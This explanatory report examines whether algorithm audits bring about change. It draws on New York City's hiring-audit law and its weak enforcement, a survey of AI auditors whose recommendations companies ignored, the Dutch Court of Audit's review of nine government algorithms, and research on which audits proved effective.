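In New York City, the public often cannot tell whether an audit exists. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for hiring audits in late 2023, about four months after Local Law 144 took effect. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed.

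The team found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software in different ways, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it makes its hiring decisions.

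Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They list seven reasons a searcher might find nothing, and the table adds what each would mean under the law.

| Why a searcher finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool. | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool. | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law. | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
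| It is still looking for an auditor. | Yes, if it is already using a tool that the law covers |
| It has an audit but keeps it private. | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices to applicants by email or post. | No, but it must still publish the audit. |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find. | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

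Some employers keep finished audits private. In a companion study, audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit containing ratios below 0.8. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result, because a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. Those fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short of the four-fifths rule, yet nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Selective publication could explain the difference, though the auditors' impressions are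 not proof.

A published audit may also go unread. Students often gave up looking for an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports gave an applicant enough information to decide whether to apply. An applicant would also need to know how the employer's human recruiters treat people like her, which no law requires the employer to publish. Few applicants are in a position to avoid biased tools and so push employers towards fairer ones, as the law's designers hoped they would.

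### A city agency that waited for complaints

Officials are better placed than applicants to read an audit critically. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. An applicant who does not know that an employer uses a tool can hardly complain that its audit is missing.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 he called it "ineffective", according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When his staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of them never reached the department. The lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying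 the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody has proved that these were violations, but the department could have raised the same questions. The Comptroller found that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

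The department agreed to carry out most of his recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because an official who sees how recruiters use a score can judge whether the law applies, which can't be determined by searching employers' websites.

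The department has become more active since then. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. In a speech in the autumn, he emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

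The new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, so the department can handle a large case that depends on data. But that case was about pay, and as of early December 2026 the department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

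The Comptroller's experience with other city agencies is a reason not to take the department's promises for granted. In 2023 he recommended how agencies should govern their own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that his staff later checked and found the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April 2026. The city had set up a steering committee and started assessing risks, but it still had no complete list of its AI tools. The City Council also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. City Hall budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further by late summer.

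### Recommendations that companies did not follow

Private companies also leave audit recommendations undone. The best-known figures are several years old and come from a 2022 paper by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. They surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. They also interviewed leaders in the field, including auditors at technology companies, for ten case entries.

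Eighty percent of the auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 65% said that companies would not commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 53% could not require changes before a system went into use. Most of the auditors also couldn't show outsiders their work. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

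The 80% would include an auditor who had made fifty recommendations and seen a client reject one, so the survey does not show what share of recommendations companies follow. Companies may also have had good reasons to reject some of them. But auditors' lack of power over what happens after an audit is a more general problem, and internal auditors faced it too. One who led audits at a social media company had seen many workshops with people affected by AI lead to "a couple of product tweaks" but never to changes in a model or its data.

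Most respondents (89%) agreed, strongly or somewhat, that companies address ethical problems with AI only when they face public pressure. Many respondents were researchers or campaigners, who may encounter companies that resist more often than companies that quietly fix faults.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit has a legal right to examine central government, so it does not depend on a client's goodwill. It reports to parliament but cannot order anyone to change an algorithm. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose nine algorithms in current use for their impact on citizens and businesses, their risk and their spread across policy areas. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had written their own the year before, after consulting many government organisations.

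The court reported in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements, including one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The other six did not. The office responsible for identity documents could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The police used the Crime Anticipation System to forecast where and when crime was likely, but did not check it for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

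The state secretary for digitisation immediately promised to work with the organisations on the faults. The auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions.

The government defended both in October 2022, in answers to the lower house of parliament published as Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022). The justice minister denied that the police were reluctant and said they were reviewing what more they could do on every point. The minister added that the auditors had rated police safeguards as fully effective 23 times, and that most of the weaker ratings were for safeguards that existed but were poorly documented. The state secretary for justice asked why the auditors considered a simple search algorithm used in migration to be high-risk, but promised to assess its impact. In a separate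 answer to the house, the government argued that the auditors had tested the police against the GDPR when another law governs police data.

A company could raise the same kinds of objection. The auditors might have avoided the argument about the GDPR by agreeing with the police beforehand on which law applied. The argument about documents is harder to avoid, because the police may have been doing checks that left no record, and an auditor cannot give credit for those.

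The police began phasing out the Crime Anticipation System on 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, attributes this to one of the police's own regular evaluations. Van Weel (2026), then justice minister, told parliament that the system had used neighbourhood data from the national statistics office up to and including 2022. The police therefore stopped using these data around the time of the audit. The audit may have influenced this change, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

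The Dutch police gave up software that predicted who would become violent much faster than they gave up their crime forecasts. They stopped using it immediately after the news site Follow the Money criticised it in 2023, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police stop algorithm that predicts who will use force in future* (2023). This does not prove that reporters are more effective than auditors, because the Court of Audit had asked the police to check the crime forecasts for bias, not to abandon them. One of the university's professors had also told the reporters that the police had never evaluated whether the violence software worked.

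The Court of Audit has continued to examine algorithms. The Dutch interior ministry told parliament that the court examines three a year as part of its annual audit of government (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The court's report on the justice ministry's 2025 accounts has a chapter on iTrechter, another police algorithm. But examining new algorithms does not show whether the organisations that failed in 2022 have fixed the ones examined then.

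The Netherlands Court of Audit also surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. For more than half of these, they had not weighed the benefits against the risks. Only 5% were in the public register. Many of the 433 were experiments, so the figures are not a direct follow-up to the 2022 audit, but they suggest that its lessons had not spread far through the government.

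### What the audits that led to change have in common

Birhane and colleagues looked for the features of effective audits in a 2024 review, which is also fairly early evidence. They compared 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 with the work of journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to consequences for the systems or their owners.

Journalists' audits had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities when allocating liver transplants. Campaign groups often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support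 for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, as were those of most consultancy audits.

This comparison favors journalists because the review set two of the most prominent newsrooms against hundreds of academic papers, many of them obscure. The review also relied on documented effects, so it would have missed a company that quietly fixed its product after a private audit.

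Birhane and colleagues concluded that the type of auditor and the timing of an audit matter less than its goal, target, scope and communication. An auditor who names a product and says what its owner should do is harder to ignore than one who reports that a class of systems may be unfair. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) similarly concludes from their review that auditors should state why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve, as well as how they will do it.

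In the Netherlands, the auditors named each algorithm and its faults, but the police and the justice ministry still disputed some of the findings. In the clearest successes, the findings were specific and someone could also impose consequences for ignoring the auditor. Judges could order Idaho to stop the cuts, and the Justice Department could take Facebook to court. X, by contrast, could decline its auditor's recommendations and hire another firm.

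The same outside pressure makes it hard to tell how much the audit itself achieved. The table lists other explanations for some of the changes.

| Audit | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Error rates fell at the companies it named. | The companies may already have been planning better versions. |
| Journalists' investigations of Facebook | Facebook agreed to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. | The Justice Department took legal action. |
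| New York City's hiring audits | One employer chose not to use its hiring tools in the city. | It may have wanted to avoid the cost of an audit, whatever the result. |
| The Comptroller's audit of New York City's enforcement | The department promised reforms and gained staff. | A new commissioner with a record of strict enforcement arrived weeks later. |
| The Dutch audit of police crime forecasts | The police phased out the system. | The police evaluated it themselves. |

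An audit may have caused some of these pressures. If a journalist's audit leads to a lawsuit and then a settlement, the journalist deserves some of the credit. But auditors also choose companies that are already in trouble and might have changed anyway.

Changes made after an audit are not always improvements. The Dutch Court of Audit noted that when the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The New York employer that gave up its hiring tools may have replaced them with recruiters who were more biased.

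The pollution experiment in Gujarat avoided most of these problems by choosing at random which factories came under the new audit rules. If New York's department cannot inspect every employer's hiring tools at once, it could likewise choose the first group at random and collect hiring records from the employers still waiting. A year later, it could compare how the two groups treat applicants, including applicants whom recruiters assess without a tool.
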